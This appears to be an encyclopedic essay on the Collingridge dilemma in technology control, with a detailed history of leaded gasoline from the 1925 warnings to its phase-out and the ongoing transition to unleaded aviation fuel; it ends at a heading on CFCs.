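# The Collingridge dilemma and the entrenchment of deployed technologies

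## What Collingridge argued in 1980

The Collingridge dilemma concerns the timing of control over technology. While a technology is new and easy to change, people know too little about its effects to say what they should change. Once the effects are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, who worked at the Technology Policy Unit of the University of Aston in Britain, set out the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. It has since become a standard reference in technology assessment, the field that studies the likely effects of technologies to advise on policy. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* traces the book's argument to nuclear power and the main sources of air and water pollution in the 1960s and 1970s, and to the older history of the automobile. Parson thinks that later experience refutes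 the bleakest reading of the dilemma.

### The two horns

Collingridge began with two conditions for avoiding a technology's harmful effects. People must know that it has or will have such effects, and they must be able to change it to avoid them. He claimed that the two conditions seldom hold at the same time. In the early stages "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify interfering, yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow." *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes a more concise version, which begins "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

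Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in gasoline, the drain on non-renewable resources or the changes in social life. Seventy years later these effects were well known but hard to reduce quickly.

Collingridge called this a dilemma without ever writing it out as one. The philosopher Marvin Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, did it for him, twice. One version sorts technologies by stage: at an early stage control is impossible, because nobody knows what to change, and at a late stage it is not feasible, because change costs too much. The other version sorts the strategies open to whoever wants control, and it is the more useful of the two:

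1. One can try to control a technology by predicting its consequences early, or by reacting to them as they unfold.
2. Early prediction fails, because predictions about new technologies are unreliable.
3. Reaction fails, because by then the technology has become rigid.
4. So the attempt at control fails either way.

Logicians call this form a constructive dilemma: P or Q; if P then R; if Q then S; therefore R or S. The form is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. The second premise is the knowledge horn, which Collingridge called the "prediction horn", and the third is the control horn. People who try to improve forecasting attack the second premise. Collingridge accepted it and attacked the third. Croy rejects the first premise, "P or Q".

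Collingridge supports the knowledge horn of the dilemma by arguing that a technology's development "depends upon a whole bundle of unknown factors". Users are among those factors. Sollie, in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*, gives the example of ARPANET, the predecessor of the internet, which its designers meant for a closed circle of academic and military users. Studying the hardware would not have revealed what the public later did with it. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* argues more generally that simulations, laboratory work and trials reduce some of the uncertainty about a new technology, but that the rest often shrinks only after the technology is introduced into society. This learning by use makes the dilemma hard to escape, because people become tied to a technology through the same use that teaches them about it.

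### Deciding under ignorance

Collingridge thought the standard forecasting tool, Bayesian decision theory, was hopeless for new technologies because decision makers cannot list all the possible outcomes in advance. A decision maker using the theory lists the possible outcomes of each option, gives each outcome a probability, revises the probabilities as evidence comes in, and picks the option with the highest expected gain. Someone making decisions about cars in 1908 would have left smog over cities of commuters off the list entirely. Collingridge called this deciding under ignorance, as distinct from deciding under risk, where the possible outcomes and their odds are at least roughly known.

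This argument drew on the philosophy of Karl Popper, who held that scientists can never prove a theory and can only expose it to tests that might refute it. Collingridge took the same view of decisions. He opposed what he called the justificationist school, which held that a decision is rational only to the extent that the people making it can justify it. Horner, who draws on Collingridge's later work, explains that people make decisions about the future but can have full information only about the past. If no one can show in advance that a decision is right, it is sensible to assume it may be wrong, watch for signs that it is, and make sure it can be undone. Collingridge called this watching "monitoring", by which he meant continually searching a decision's actual consequences for evidence of error, not just checking that a system performs as promised.

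So he asked why developed technologies are so hard to control. His answer was entrenchment, in which other technologies, investments, habits and interests adjust to a technology until changing it means changing them as well. A car that burns a different fuel, for example, needs different filling stations, refineries and mechanics. The preface to his book describes a technology that has become "part of the whole economic and social fabric" by the time anyone discovers its bad effects. *Ensuring Responsible Outcomes from Technology* (2019) draws from Collingridge that entrenchment also increases debate and gives the status quo an unfair advantage in it. Lock-in is the strong form of entrenchment, in which users stay with one option even though a better one exists or could have been had.

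Collingridge's other terms describe decisions that avoid this fate, and one invented example can illustrate them all. Suppose a town has to connect a new housing estate with its center but does not know how many residents will make the trip. It can run buses or dig a metro line.

*Corrigibility* is how quickly and cheaply people can find and correct a mistaken decision. The bus plan is highly corrigible because the town can spot a mistake from a few weeks of ticket sales, will have lost little money on half-empty buses by then, and can send the buses somewhere else. *Control cost* is the cost of correcting the mistake once it is found. For the buses this is the cost of a new timetable, and for the metro it is the write-off of a tunnel. *Flexibility* means keeping options open. After a year of running buses the town can still choose a tram or a metro, but after a year of digging it has already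 spent the money. *Insensitivity to error* means that a wrong choice, if soon found and remedied, leads to a result close to what the right choice would have given. If half the expected passengers turn up, a town that chose buses ends up nearly as well off as if it had guessed correctly, unlike a town that dug a tunnel.

(Researchers in AI safety use the word corrigibility for something else. There, as *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) explains, it is a system's disposition to tolerate or even assist correction by its operators. Collingridge's term applies to decisions and technologies, and a bus has no disposition either way.)

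Collingridge acknowledged that keeping a decision correctable has costs. If the estate fills up, buses will cost more per passenger than a metro would have. But he seems to use "control cost" in two senses. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), take the definition from page 33 of the book, the cost of applying a remedy. By that definition, an easily controlled decision has a low control cost. Croy quotes a sentence from page 38 in which corrigibility usually has to be "paid for by high control costs". There the phrase seems to mean the cost of keeping a decision correctable: monitoring, spare capacity and lost economies of scale. A town that spends more on keeping a decision correctable will usually spend less on correcting it.

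### What makes a technology inflexible

Over several books, Collingridge looked for common features of technologies that are hard to correct. He studied system-built high-rise housing, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle, and repeatedly found long lead times, large units, high capital cost and dependence on specialized infrastructure.

Each of these features makes mistakes harder to correct. If a plant takes ten years to build, no one learns of its faults for ten years, and by then its owners may have ordered several more. When units are large, there are fewer of them, so there is less variety to learn from and each failure removes a bigger share of the total. High capital cost puts most of the money at risk before operation begins. Specialized infrastructure has little value for any other purpose, so abandoning the technology means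 abandoning the infrastructure too. Engineers choose these features because they often bring economies of scale once everything is running. Collingridge argued that they also bring diseconomies, in slow response and high control costs, which appear only if the decision turns out to be a mistake.

When nobody can estimate the control cost beforehand, Collingridge's rule of thumb was to prefer the option with low fixed costs. In his later work he went further, arguing that people should avoid decisions they cannot take incrementally. He drew on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who defended making policy in small steps, with the affected groups continually adjusting to one another. Collingridge wanted those groups to share power, each with a veto. Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to identify the affected groups or how to give them influence against stronger interests.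 They add that problems such as climate change seem to require fast, large-scale change, which is hard to achieve in small steps.

Competition between firms, states or regional blocs is a non-technical obstacle to controlling technology. Collingridge thought it could reduce variety, because once everybody assumes that a certain technology will dominate, competitors race to perfect it and stop looking at alternatives. Even people who doubt the direction then find it hard to act on their doubts.

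The dogmatism of experts is another. People whose standing depends on an entrenched technology find ways to shield it from criticism, most easily where scrutiny is light, secret or done by people who lack independence. Collingridge thought experts tended to be too optimistic and too technical, and to serve the large organizations and governments that commissioned their work. Unequal funding made this worse, as did the dominance of a field by a few authorities, a problem he knew from his work on lead in petrol. He saw nothing wrong with scientists acting as advocates, provided that several sides had advocates and everyone expected them to disagree.

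### What the dilemma assumes, and what its readers leave out

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, take the dilemma apart and find assumptions in it about time, knowledge and power.

The assumption about time is that a technology moves in a line from research through development to the market, from an early stage to a late one. Liebert and Schmidt note that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. A technology can also become entrenched before its effects are known. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation* describes how the sugar industry and others gained a firm grip on biofuel production while the evidence about the fuels' sustainability was still inconclusive. Policymakers there faced the control horn of the dilemma without the knowledge that is supposed to come with it. Collingridge's argument does not rule out this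 situation, which is worse than the one he described.

In the dilemma, knowledge means only factual, and preferably quantitative, knowledge of consequences. But a person who cannot forecast the effects of a research program may still know what its sponsors want from it. Liebert and Schmidt think this matters more than it used to, because so much science is now "technoscience", research that aims at some use from the beginning. People can debate its purposes before it has had any consequences.

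The assumption about power is that control comes from outside, typically from politicians who steer a technology as an engineer adjusts a machine. Liebert and Schmidt note that Collingridge sometimes uses the passive voice, which leaves the controller unnamed. They think researchers and many other participants shape a technology from the inside, and that a theory of control should include them.

These objections apply to the dilemma as people usually quote it, and less to the whole book. Liebert and Schmidt themselves say that Collingridge criticizes the dilemma and then proposes ways to keep a technology controllable. Genus and Stirling reviewed the literature on responsible research and innovation, a science policy movement that the European Union built into its Horizon 2020 research funding. They complain that its authors cite the dilemma constantly but engage rather little with the rest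 of Collingridge's argument. Many don't discuss his remedy, and those who do tend to reduce it to monitoring and corrigibility, leaving out most of what he listed beside them: keeping options open, insensitivity to error, managing entrenchment, curbing the dogmatism of experts, avoiding diseconomies of scale, and escaping the "hedging circle", in which generous forecasts of demand help to create the demand.

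*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) faults the dilemma for identifying a timing problem without explaining the epistemic mechanisms that produce it. This criticism has some force against the knowledge horn, where "a whole bundle of unknown factors" explains little, but Collingridge did offer entrenchment as the mechanism behind the control horn. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) observes that when policy adopts his remedy of flexibility, it often reduces it to periodic evaluation. In practice, this means a report every few years on a system that nobody is in a position to alter. Nordmann, in *A forensics of wishing*, questions the whole attempt to solve the dilemma because it treats the future as an object of technical design. This objection applies less to Collingridge than to some of his followers, since his advice was about how to act without knowing the future.

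### How much corrigibility to buy

Croy objects to Collingridge's remedy itself. Corrigibility costs money, and no developer can spend the entire budget on finding and fixing errors. Deciding how much to spend requires some idea of what monitoring will cost, how bad the errors will be and how long they will take to correct. By Collingridge's own premise, nobody has that idea early in a technology's life, when flexibility is supposed to be most available. If it was impossible in 1908 to foresee what cars would do to the air, it was just as impossible to price a system for monitoring air pollution, or even to know that anyone should want one.

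Croy makes a related argument about keeping options open. Every decision closes some options and opens others, he argues, and the number left is always practically infinite, so it makes no sense to maximize it. People want to keep the *desirable* options, and identifying those again requires prediction. The fact that mistakes will happen doesn't by itself justify keeping options open, since they may be rare or trivial. Speed also sometimes matters more, and Croy mentions the race to the moon and the search for a cure for AIDS as cases where a less flexible approach may be just as reasonable, or more so.

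Collingridge had an answer to this sort of criticism in his 1982 book *Critical Decision Making*. He imagines a controller who steers a system through an environment by adjusting certain variables, and each adjustment takes time to work. The payoff depends on how the system and the environment interact, which the controller cannot predict under ignorance. A controller choosing between two systems can therefore rely only on what is known about the systems. He concludes that flexibility is "to be judged from the system itself", with no need for information about the environment.

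He is right that one can measure flexibility this way, or a good part of it. It takes no population forecast to see that a town can move a bus sooner than a tunnel. But Croy was asking whether the extra flexibility is worth its price. Suppose the bus plan costs the town 2 million more than the metro over its life if the estate fills, and saves it 18 million if the estate stays half empty. If *q* is the chance of a half-empty estate, the buses have the lower expected cost when 18*q* is greater than 2(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above one in ten. An engineer can work out much of the 2 million and the 18 million by studying buses and tunnels, but not *q*. For a harm like smog, the saving is unknown as well, because it depends on lungs, weather and how many people end up driving.

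So Croy is right about the logic. But the arithmetic also shows that the advice requires little prediction. If the corrigible option costs no more than its rival, any chance of error favors it, and Collingridge's reply is sufficient as it stands. If it costs somewhat more, the town needs to know only whether the chance of error is above or below some threshold, which is far easier to judge than what the estate will look like in twenty years. Past experience is often enough to judge this. Genus and Stirling read Collingridge as saying that the knowledge needed to avoid big mistakes may concern a whole class of similar decisions, even when nobody yet has operational knowledge of the technology in question. His four marks of inflexibility are knowledge of that kind. Using them is still a form of prediction, and his stricter statements about ignorance leave no room for it, but his own case studies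 seem to rely on it.

Croy reaches a similar conclusion. He says that if we knew nothing about a technology's consequences, we would have no reason to prefer the corrigible path and might as well choose at random. But such ignorance is rare. The electric car of 1990 was new, yet its consequences were much easier to forecast than those of the automobile in 1908. Most technologies fall between these extremes, and for them Croy recommends developing a variety of options and making sure that some are corrigible. This is a weaker and more practical demand than Collingridge's. Liebert and Schmidt worry that taking all of Collingridge's criteria seriously might stop people from developing new technologies.

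### Models and weights

Collingridge mostly had physical plant in mind, but his argument now appears regularly in writing about artificial intelligence. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* argues that AI makes the dilemma worse, because organizations keep deploying it in high-stakes sectors and critical infrastructure, where people may recognize the harm only after it is significant. An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a program whose behavior comes mainly from a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the model's outputs fit the examples and feedback it receives. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. With a hosted model, the developer or a cloud company keeps the file on its own machines and users send requests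 over the internet, so the company can alter, restrict or switch off the model for everyone at once. With a downloadable model, usually called an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file. Users can then run and modify copies on their own hardware, and a later correction from the developer reaches only those who choose to install it.

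## Leaded gasoline: warned against in 1925, removed decades later

Collingridge listed the lead in gasoline among the effects of the car that nobody could have predicted in 1908. But by 1922, a year before leaded gasoline went on sale, scientists were predicting that it would cause harm. American refiners then added lead for more than six decades. The case is awkward for the knowledge horn of the dilemma, because some people foresaw the harm while change was still easy.

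### Knock and its cures

In a gasoline engine, a piston compresses a mixture of fuel and air, a spark lights it, and a flame moves smoothly across the cylinder. The burning gas squeezes and heats the last of the mixture, which sometimes explodes before the flame reaches it. The shock waves make a metallic ringing that engineers call knock. Knock wastes power and in bad cases destroys the engine. Higher compression makes an engine more efficient but also makes knock worse. A fuel's octane number measures its resistance to knock, on a scale where one hydrocarbon that knocks very easily scores 0 and another that hardly knocks scores 100.

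Charles Kettering and Thomas Midgley of General Motors began looking for a chemical cure for engine knock in 1916. Midgley, who later invented CFCs, found some 143 substances that reduced knock, according to *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead* (McEvoy, 1979), a doctoral thesis that Collingridge supervised. General Motors chose tetraethyl lead, an oily liquid that its laboratory first tested in December 1921. In the heat of the cylinder, the compound breaks down into fine particles of lead oxide, which interrupt the chemical reactions that cause knock. Two to four grams were enough for a gallon of gasoline and cost about a penny. Lead oxide left in the engine would have fouled it, so manufacturers mixed in other compounds that turned the oxide into a vapor, which carried the lead out through the exhaust and into the street.

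Ethanol also stopped knock. In October 1921 Midgley drove a high-compression car from Dayton to an engineers' meeting in Indianapolis on a blend containing 30% alcohol, and told his audience that alcohol had "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages". One disadvantage was the price, since alcohol made from straw and cornstalks would have cost two dollars a gallon. Kettering at first saw lead as a bridge to ethanol. Like many engineers of the time, he expected oil to run short. Kovarik explains in *Special motives* that Kettering wanted tetraethyl lead so that carmakers could build high-compression engines, which would adapt more easily to ethanol when the oil ran out.

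The profits on lead changed this. According to Kovarik's *ETHYL* (2005), Midgley calculated in 1923 that General Motors could capture a fifth of the gasoline market and make three cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. In 1924 General Motors and Standard Oil set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive, with the chemical company DuPont as a partner. By April 1925 Midgley was telling chemists that tetraethyl lead was "the only material available" to prevent engine knock, although two dozen other industrial countries were routinely using alternatives, mostly alcohol blends.

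It is less certain that ethanol could have supplied the whole American market at an affordable price. A corn-alcohol blend called Agrol reached 2,000 filling stations in the 1930s, but it cost dealers a penny a gallon more to handle than leaded gasoline, and its plant had closed by 1939. Agrol also had to compete with Ethyl, which refused to supply its additive to wholesalers who used alcohol in their other fuels until it lost an antitrust case in 1940 over its control of dealers. Ethanol was therefore a working substitute in 1925, though probably a more expensive one, and nobody gave it a fair trial.

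### The warnings of 1922 to 1925

The first official warning came from Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor who knew that the military had considered tetraethyl lead as a weapon. In 1922 he told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets and be a "serious menace to the public health". The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked General Motors whether it had looked into this. Midgley replied that the company had thought hard about the danger but had not yet run experiments. He expected an ordinary street to have too little lead to detect.

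General Motors then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust. According to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, the bureau had to submit drafts to Ethyl for "comments, criticism and approval", and its staff wrote "ethyl" in place of "lead" even in internal letters. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and expert on poison gas, had already turned down an offer from General Motors to study the additive because he wanted more freedom than the company would allow.

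In October 1924 workers making tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent. Five died within a week. Others had died at plants in Dayton and at DuPont's works in southern New Jersey, where the men called their building the "house of butterflies" after the insects they hallucinated. The total is uncertain. Needleman and Gee give at least eleven deaths at the three sites, and Kovarik at least nineteen. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline. The Bureau of Mines published reassuring results from its animal tests the same month. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading expert on industrial lead poisoning, pointed out that the bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and let no lead dust build up in them.

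The Surgeon General called a conference in Washington in May 1925, with more than 100 people from industry and public health. He had planned to spend two or three days on alternatives to lead, but the meeting ended in under seven hours and nobody discussed them. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments. Hamilton asked how anyone could control lead across a whole country when it was hard enough inside a factory. People remember the conference for Henderson's forecast that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded gasoline would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed.

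Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. The committee had seven months, examined 252 chauffeurs, garage workers and factory hands, and found "no good grounds" for a ban. But it also warned that much wider use might create a greater hazard and that longer exposure might eventually cause chronic disease. It said the Public Health Service should continue the research with money from Congress. The service never did the research. In 1926 it recommended a maximum of 3 cubic centimeters of tetraethyl lead per gallon, Ethyl accepted, and sales resumed.

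### Was the harm really unknown?

Henderson's forecast closely anticipated the dilemma that Collingridge described fifty-five years later. But it also poses a problem for the dilemma, because Henderson foresaw the harm at a stage when Collingridge assumed observers could not.

In 1925, people knew that lead was a poison, that it built up in the body, and that exhaust would spread it wherever people drove. They did not know how much of it someone on a busy street would absorb, or whether so small an amount did any harm. No study could have answered the second question at the time, because nobody had yet breathed the exhaust for twenty years. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio Department of Health, who was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, told the conference that 27 months of public use should have been enough to reveal any poisoning. This was a bad argument because lead harms people slowly as it builds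 up. Such mistakes are likely when people rely on learning by use and the harm takes longer to appear than the technology takes to spread.

On a strict reading, the knowledge horn of the dilemma survives, because proof of harm at street levels did have to wait for mass exposure. But Collingridge claimed that early on "not enough can be known" to justify control, and how much is enough depends on how disruptive control would be. In 1925 it would have disrupted little. Leaded gasoline had been on sale for about two years, few engines depended on it, and motorists kept driving when Ethyl itself withdrew it for months. A well-founded suspicion would seem to be enough to justify such a measure. Several physicians at the conference argued that Ethyl should have to show its product was safe. Howard and his colleagues succeeded in placing the burden of proof on the physicians instead, and after that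 the missing knowledge counted in favor of lead.

The warnings were harder to judge in 1925 than they look in hindsight. Henderson had also told reporters that a faulty car on Fifth Avenue might release enough gas to cause mania in people along the avenue, and the damage lead turned out to do was nothing like that. An official at the time could not easily have told his good forecast from his bad one, but did not need to. Continuing to study the people exposed, as the committee advised, would have cost little compared with the profits at stake, and independent researchers would very likely have found evidence of harm in less than forty years.

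### Eighty micrograms

For those forty years, Ethyl and General Motors paid for and carried out all the research on tetraethyl lead. Most of it came from Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist in Cincinnati who ran a laboratory that Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors had founded with a gift of $130,000. Kehoe compared men who handled the additive with men in other jobs at the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that lead in the body was normal. When critics objected that everyone in the plant had been breathing lead, he went to a remote farming village outside Mexico City. He found lead there too, and took it as proof that lead was a natural part of human life and harmless at ordinary levels.

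Kehoe also held that lead did harm only above 80 micrograms per 100 milliliters of blood. In the 1970s people in British cities typically had between 10 and 25, well below that threshold. However, he had derived it from workers in the lead industry, and as McEvoy points out, these were adult men, and employers had screened out the ones who were sensitive to lead. Kehoe was also looking for harm that a doctor can see, such as abdominal pain, vomiting or general debility, so his threshold was of little use for judging slight effects on children's mental development. It still kept the question open, because anyone who claimed harm at 20 micrograms had to explain away the only large body of data in existence, which Kehoe's backers owned.

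Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, challenged Kehoe's account of normal lead levels. Patterson had worked out the age of the Earth from lead isotopes, which required keeping stray lead out of his samples. He found so much that he began to ask where it came from. He measured lead in Greenland ice, deep-sea tuna and mummies from before the Iron Age, and concluded that modern people carried some 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. In 1965 he argued that natural blood lead should be around 0.2 micrograms per 100 milliliters. If so, Kehoe's Mexican villagers, at up to 15, had been contaminated all along, and the levels he called normal were common but not natural.

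Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal and recommended publication so that others could demolish it. Patterson refused research money from Ethyl. Soon afterwards, the Public Health Service did not renew its contract with him, and the American Petroleum Institute ended its own. He still testified to the Senate in 1966, a week after Kehoe, and from 1970 the federal government paid for independent studies of children.

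Herbert Needleman, who did one of those studies, collected the milk teeth of more than 2,000 children, since teeth keep a record of past exposure that blood does not. In 1979 he reported that the more lead a child's teeth contained, the lower the child's IQ tended to be, with an average loss of about 5 points. Industry scientists called this small. It may be small for one child, but it has a large effect at the extremes of a population. With an average IQ of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2.3% of children score below 70 and have severe difficulties, and the same share score above 130 and are exceptionally gifted. If the average drops to 95 and nothing else changes, the share below 70 roughly doubles to 4.8%, and the share above 130 falls by more than half to 1.0%.

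Official thresholds for lead in blood fell as the evidence of harm grew. In the 1960s, the US Centers for Disease Control considered 60 micrograms per deciliter an elevated level for a child. It later lowered the threshold to 40 and then, in the 1970s, to 30. Researchers have since found effects on IQ at 5 micrograms per deciliter. Britain moved more slowly. Sutton's history of the campaign against leaded gasoline describes how colleagues dismissed the chemist Derek Bryce-Smith, who spent years warning about it. One air pollution researcher recalled that Bryce-Smith "had a bee in his bonnet" and that the lead in street air had been quite low. The official Lawther Report endorsed that reassuring view in 1980, the year Collingridge published his book.

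People had forgotten the 1925 debate over leaded gasoline. None of the lawyers who fought over lead in the American courts in 1974 knew it had taken place. Collingridge's argument assumes that knowledge of a technology accumulates over time, but in this case some of it was lost, including most of what engineers had known about substitutes for lead.

### What had grown up around lead

By then leaded gasoline was fully entrenched and hard to control. McEvoy's thesis, submitted at Aston in October 1979, describes in detail what removing lead from British gasoline would have involved.

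Engines and refineries had developed together. Lead was a cheap way to raise the octane number of fuel, so designers raised compression. Higher compression created demand for higher-octane fuel, which refiners met by adding more lead, a cycle McEvoy calls positive feedback. Raising the compression ratio from 7:1 to 9.5:1 made an engine about 10% more efficient but required fuel rated about ten octane numbers higher. By the 1970s most European cars needed fuel of about 99 octane, but refineries normally produced 93 to 95 and used lead to make up the difference. Lead also protected the valve seats of older engines, which wore away quickly without it.

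One way to do without lead was to refine better gasoline. Refiners would have needed more crude oil and new plant, which took about five years to build. The other was to design cars for ordinary fuel. The first suitable models would have taken five years and replacing the old cars another seven or eight, about thirteen in all. McEvoy estimated that the refinery route would cost Britain $14 billion or more in 1976 money. This included about $1.2 billion for new equipment, plus $445 million a year for extra processing and $866 million a year for extra crude oil. At his discount rate of 10%, a permanent annual cost is worth ten times one year's payment, so the total in billions of dollars is 1.2 + 4.45 + 8.66, or about 14.3.

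He compared this with fitting every car with a lead trap, a box of steel wool or metal lath in the exhaust system that caught more than half of the lead. The traps would have cost $322 million to $546 million.

| Measure | Cost, 1976 dollars | Fall in an adult man's blood lead (micrograms per 100 ml, from 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all lead | at least $14 billion | 5.9 |
| Cut lead by two thirds, to 0.15 grams per liter | $1.9 to $3.5 billion | 3.9 |
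| Fit traps to all cars | $0.3 to $0.5 billion | 2.9 to 4.6 |

Removing lead would have cost about $1,000 for each of Britain's 14 million cars, against $23 to $39 for traps, which would have given at least half of the benefit. McEvoy also thought the traps were easier to reverse (in Collingridge's terms, more corrigible), an argument that plainly shows his supervisor's influence. If later research found lead harmless, the country could simply stop fitting traps, whereas the money refiners had spent on new plant would be "irretrievably lost".

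Traps were probably the wrong choice, or at least a poor place to stop. The research did not clear lead, so being able to reverse the decision brought no benefit. Traps would have left the engines, the refineries and the additive business as they were, which helps explain why the two companies developing them were Ethyl and Associated Octel, Britain's only maker of the additive. The cost figures also came largely from additive makers and refiners, as McEvoy acknowledged, and he used the worst case for crude oil. He measured benefit by the lead in the blood of a standard adult man, although children were most at risk. Still, the reasoning was not foolish for 1979. McEvoy himself wrote that anyone deciding about lead had to do so in a state of gross ignorance. But the case shows how Collingridge's preference for flexible remedies can favor an entrenched technology, because the remedy that is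 easiest to undo is often the one that changes least.

The makers of lead additives also had a financial reason not to replace them. Over dinner, Needleman once asked a man from DuPont why a company with so many excellent chemists had not developed a safer additive. The man said that DuPont's economists expected gasoline sales to level off and could not justify spending $100 million on research.

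### How the United States removed it

Removing lead from gasoline became possible when carmakers turned against it. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. The Clean Air Act of 1970 then set strict limits on carbon monoxide and other exhaust gases, and the most promising way to meet them was the catalytic converter, which passes exhaust over a platinum catalyst. Lead coats the platinum and ruins it. So General Motors, which had brought leaded gasoline to market, announced in 1970 that lead would have to be removed.

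The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required filling stations to offer a lead-free grade from July 1974 so that lead would not damage catalytic converters. It also limited the lead in other gasoline to protect health, because its medical officers feared that lead would come back if somebody found a substitute for platinum. The lead-free grade had an octane number of only 91, and carmakers lowered compression to suit it, which reversed McEvoy's feedback loop. Old cars could keep burning leaded fuel until they wore out, so nobody had to convert them.

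The EPA's final rule of December 1973 lowered the limit on lead in steps, allowing an average of 1.7 grams per gallon across all of a refiner's gasoline in 1975 and 0.5 grams in 1979. Ethyl and DuPont sued. The industry claimed in a newspaper advertisement that removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the EPA estimated 30,000. The companies won at first, when the court called the rule "arbitrary and capricious", but they lost on appeal in 1976. The appeal court held that under the Clean Air Act regulators should act before the harm occurs and ideally prevent it. The agency therefore did not have to prove that lead from exhaust alone was poisoning people, a reversal of the approach taken in 1925.

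In 1982 the EPA changed the basis of the limit to leaded gasoline only, at 1.1 grams per gallon, and let refineries trade. A refinery that used less lead than the limit earned credits, which it could sell to one that used more. Suppose a refinery makes 10 million gallons at 0.9 grams. Its credit is

(1.1 − 0.9) × 10,000,000 = 2,000,000 grams.

A second refinery with older equipment makes 10 million gallons at 1.3 grams per gallon and is 2 million grams over. It buys the credits and complies. Together the two have used 22 million grams, the same as if each had used 1.1 grams per gallon, but the second has gained time to rebuild. Trading was useful because refineries differed so much. McEvoy had found that complex plants could adjust to less lead fairly well, while simple ones would struggle. In *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, Kerr and Newell followed American refineries from 1971 to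 1995 to test the theory that trading gives better incentives to install new equipment than a fixed standard does. They found evidence that the form of regulation affected which refineries adopted the equipment.

From 1985 refineries could also save credits for later, which made the steepest cuts easier to meet: to 0.5 grams per gallon that July and 0.1 grams in January 1986. Under the 0.1 gram limit, the 2 million grams of credits in the example would let a refinery produce 5 million gallons at 0.5 grams. Trading ended in 1987, when little leaded gasoline was left. The 0.1 gram limit took effect about twelve years after the 1973 rule, close to the thirteen years McEvoy allowed for redesigning cars and waiting for the old ones to disappear.

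Between 1976 and 1980 refiners halved their use of lead, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. National surveys found that the average for children aged one to five fell from about 15 micrograms per 100 milliliters in the late 1970s to under 4 around 1990. Some of that drop was due to other measures, such as the end of lead solder in food cans. But air lead closely followed gasoline lead, falling by 71% between 1975 and 1984 while the lead in gasoline fell by 73%. McEvoy's model had predicted that removing all the lead from British gasoline would lower an adult's blood lead by 35%. Removing half lowered Americans' blood lead by slightly more than that, which suggests that the model underestimated the benefit, though the two countries are not strictly comparable.

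Removal also turned out cheaper than the industry had said. In 1985, the EPA's economists estimated that the cut from 1.1 to 0.1 grams of lead per gallon would cost roughly $600 million the following year. They estimated the benefits at several times that amount, even without the effect on adults' blood pressure, the largest and least certain benefit. Much of the rest came from savings on children's medical care and special schooling, and on car maintenance. Most of Europe finished its phase-out between 1998 and 2005. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in July 2021, ninety-eight years after the first sale.

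### The fuel that still has lead

Small piston-engine aircraft still use leaded gasoline. Their standard fuel in the United States is 100LL, which is made for high-compression engines, and the EPA has found that lead from these aircraft endangers public health. In 2024 Congress set a goal of ending the fuel's use by the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (July 2026) lists what is still unknown: which fuel will replace 100LL, what the change will cost aircraft owners, and whether pilots can mix the new fuels.

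Three unleaded fuels are candidates to replace 100LL, the leaded aviation gasoline, and their makers say that pilots can mix each one with 100LL but not with a rival's fuel. The FAA is leaving the choice to the market and admits that different regions could end up with incompatible fuels. Even after the FAA approves a fuel, every aircraft will need at least a new placard, revised operating information and a logbook entry, usually from a certified mechanic, and some will need new engine parts (Ryan, 2026, *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here*). A replacement that every owner could pour in without other changes is "not feasible", according to *FAA refines unleaded fuel transition framework*, an article from AOPA, the main American association of private pilots.

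The agency expects to finish testing in spring 2027 and to gather experience in the market until mid-to-late 2028, which leaves little more than two years to convert the country. AIN (2026), an aviation news service, reports that the agency has indicated the deadlines may slip. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, complained that the draft plan did not meaningfully discuss how the lead affects people's health in the meantime.

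Aviation has had no equivalent of the catalytic converter, which turned car manufacturers against lead. Because engine failure in an aircraft can kill, Congress also required every airport that sold leaded 100LL in 2022 to keep it available through 2030, as the National Academies' *Understanding the Transition to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) explains. Any of these airports that wants to sell unleaded fuel must therefore be able to supply both. Offering unleaded fuel has not been enough to make pilots switch, either. Montgomery-Gibbs Executive Airport in San Diego sells an unleaded fuel, but it still sold more than a million gallons of leaded fuel in two years, Walsh (2026) reports in *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales*.

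## CFCs: a treaty signed while the science was unsettled

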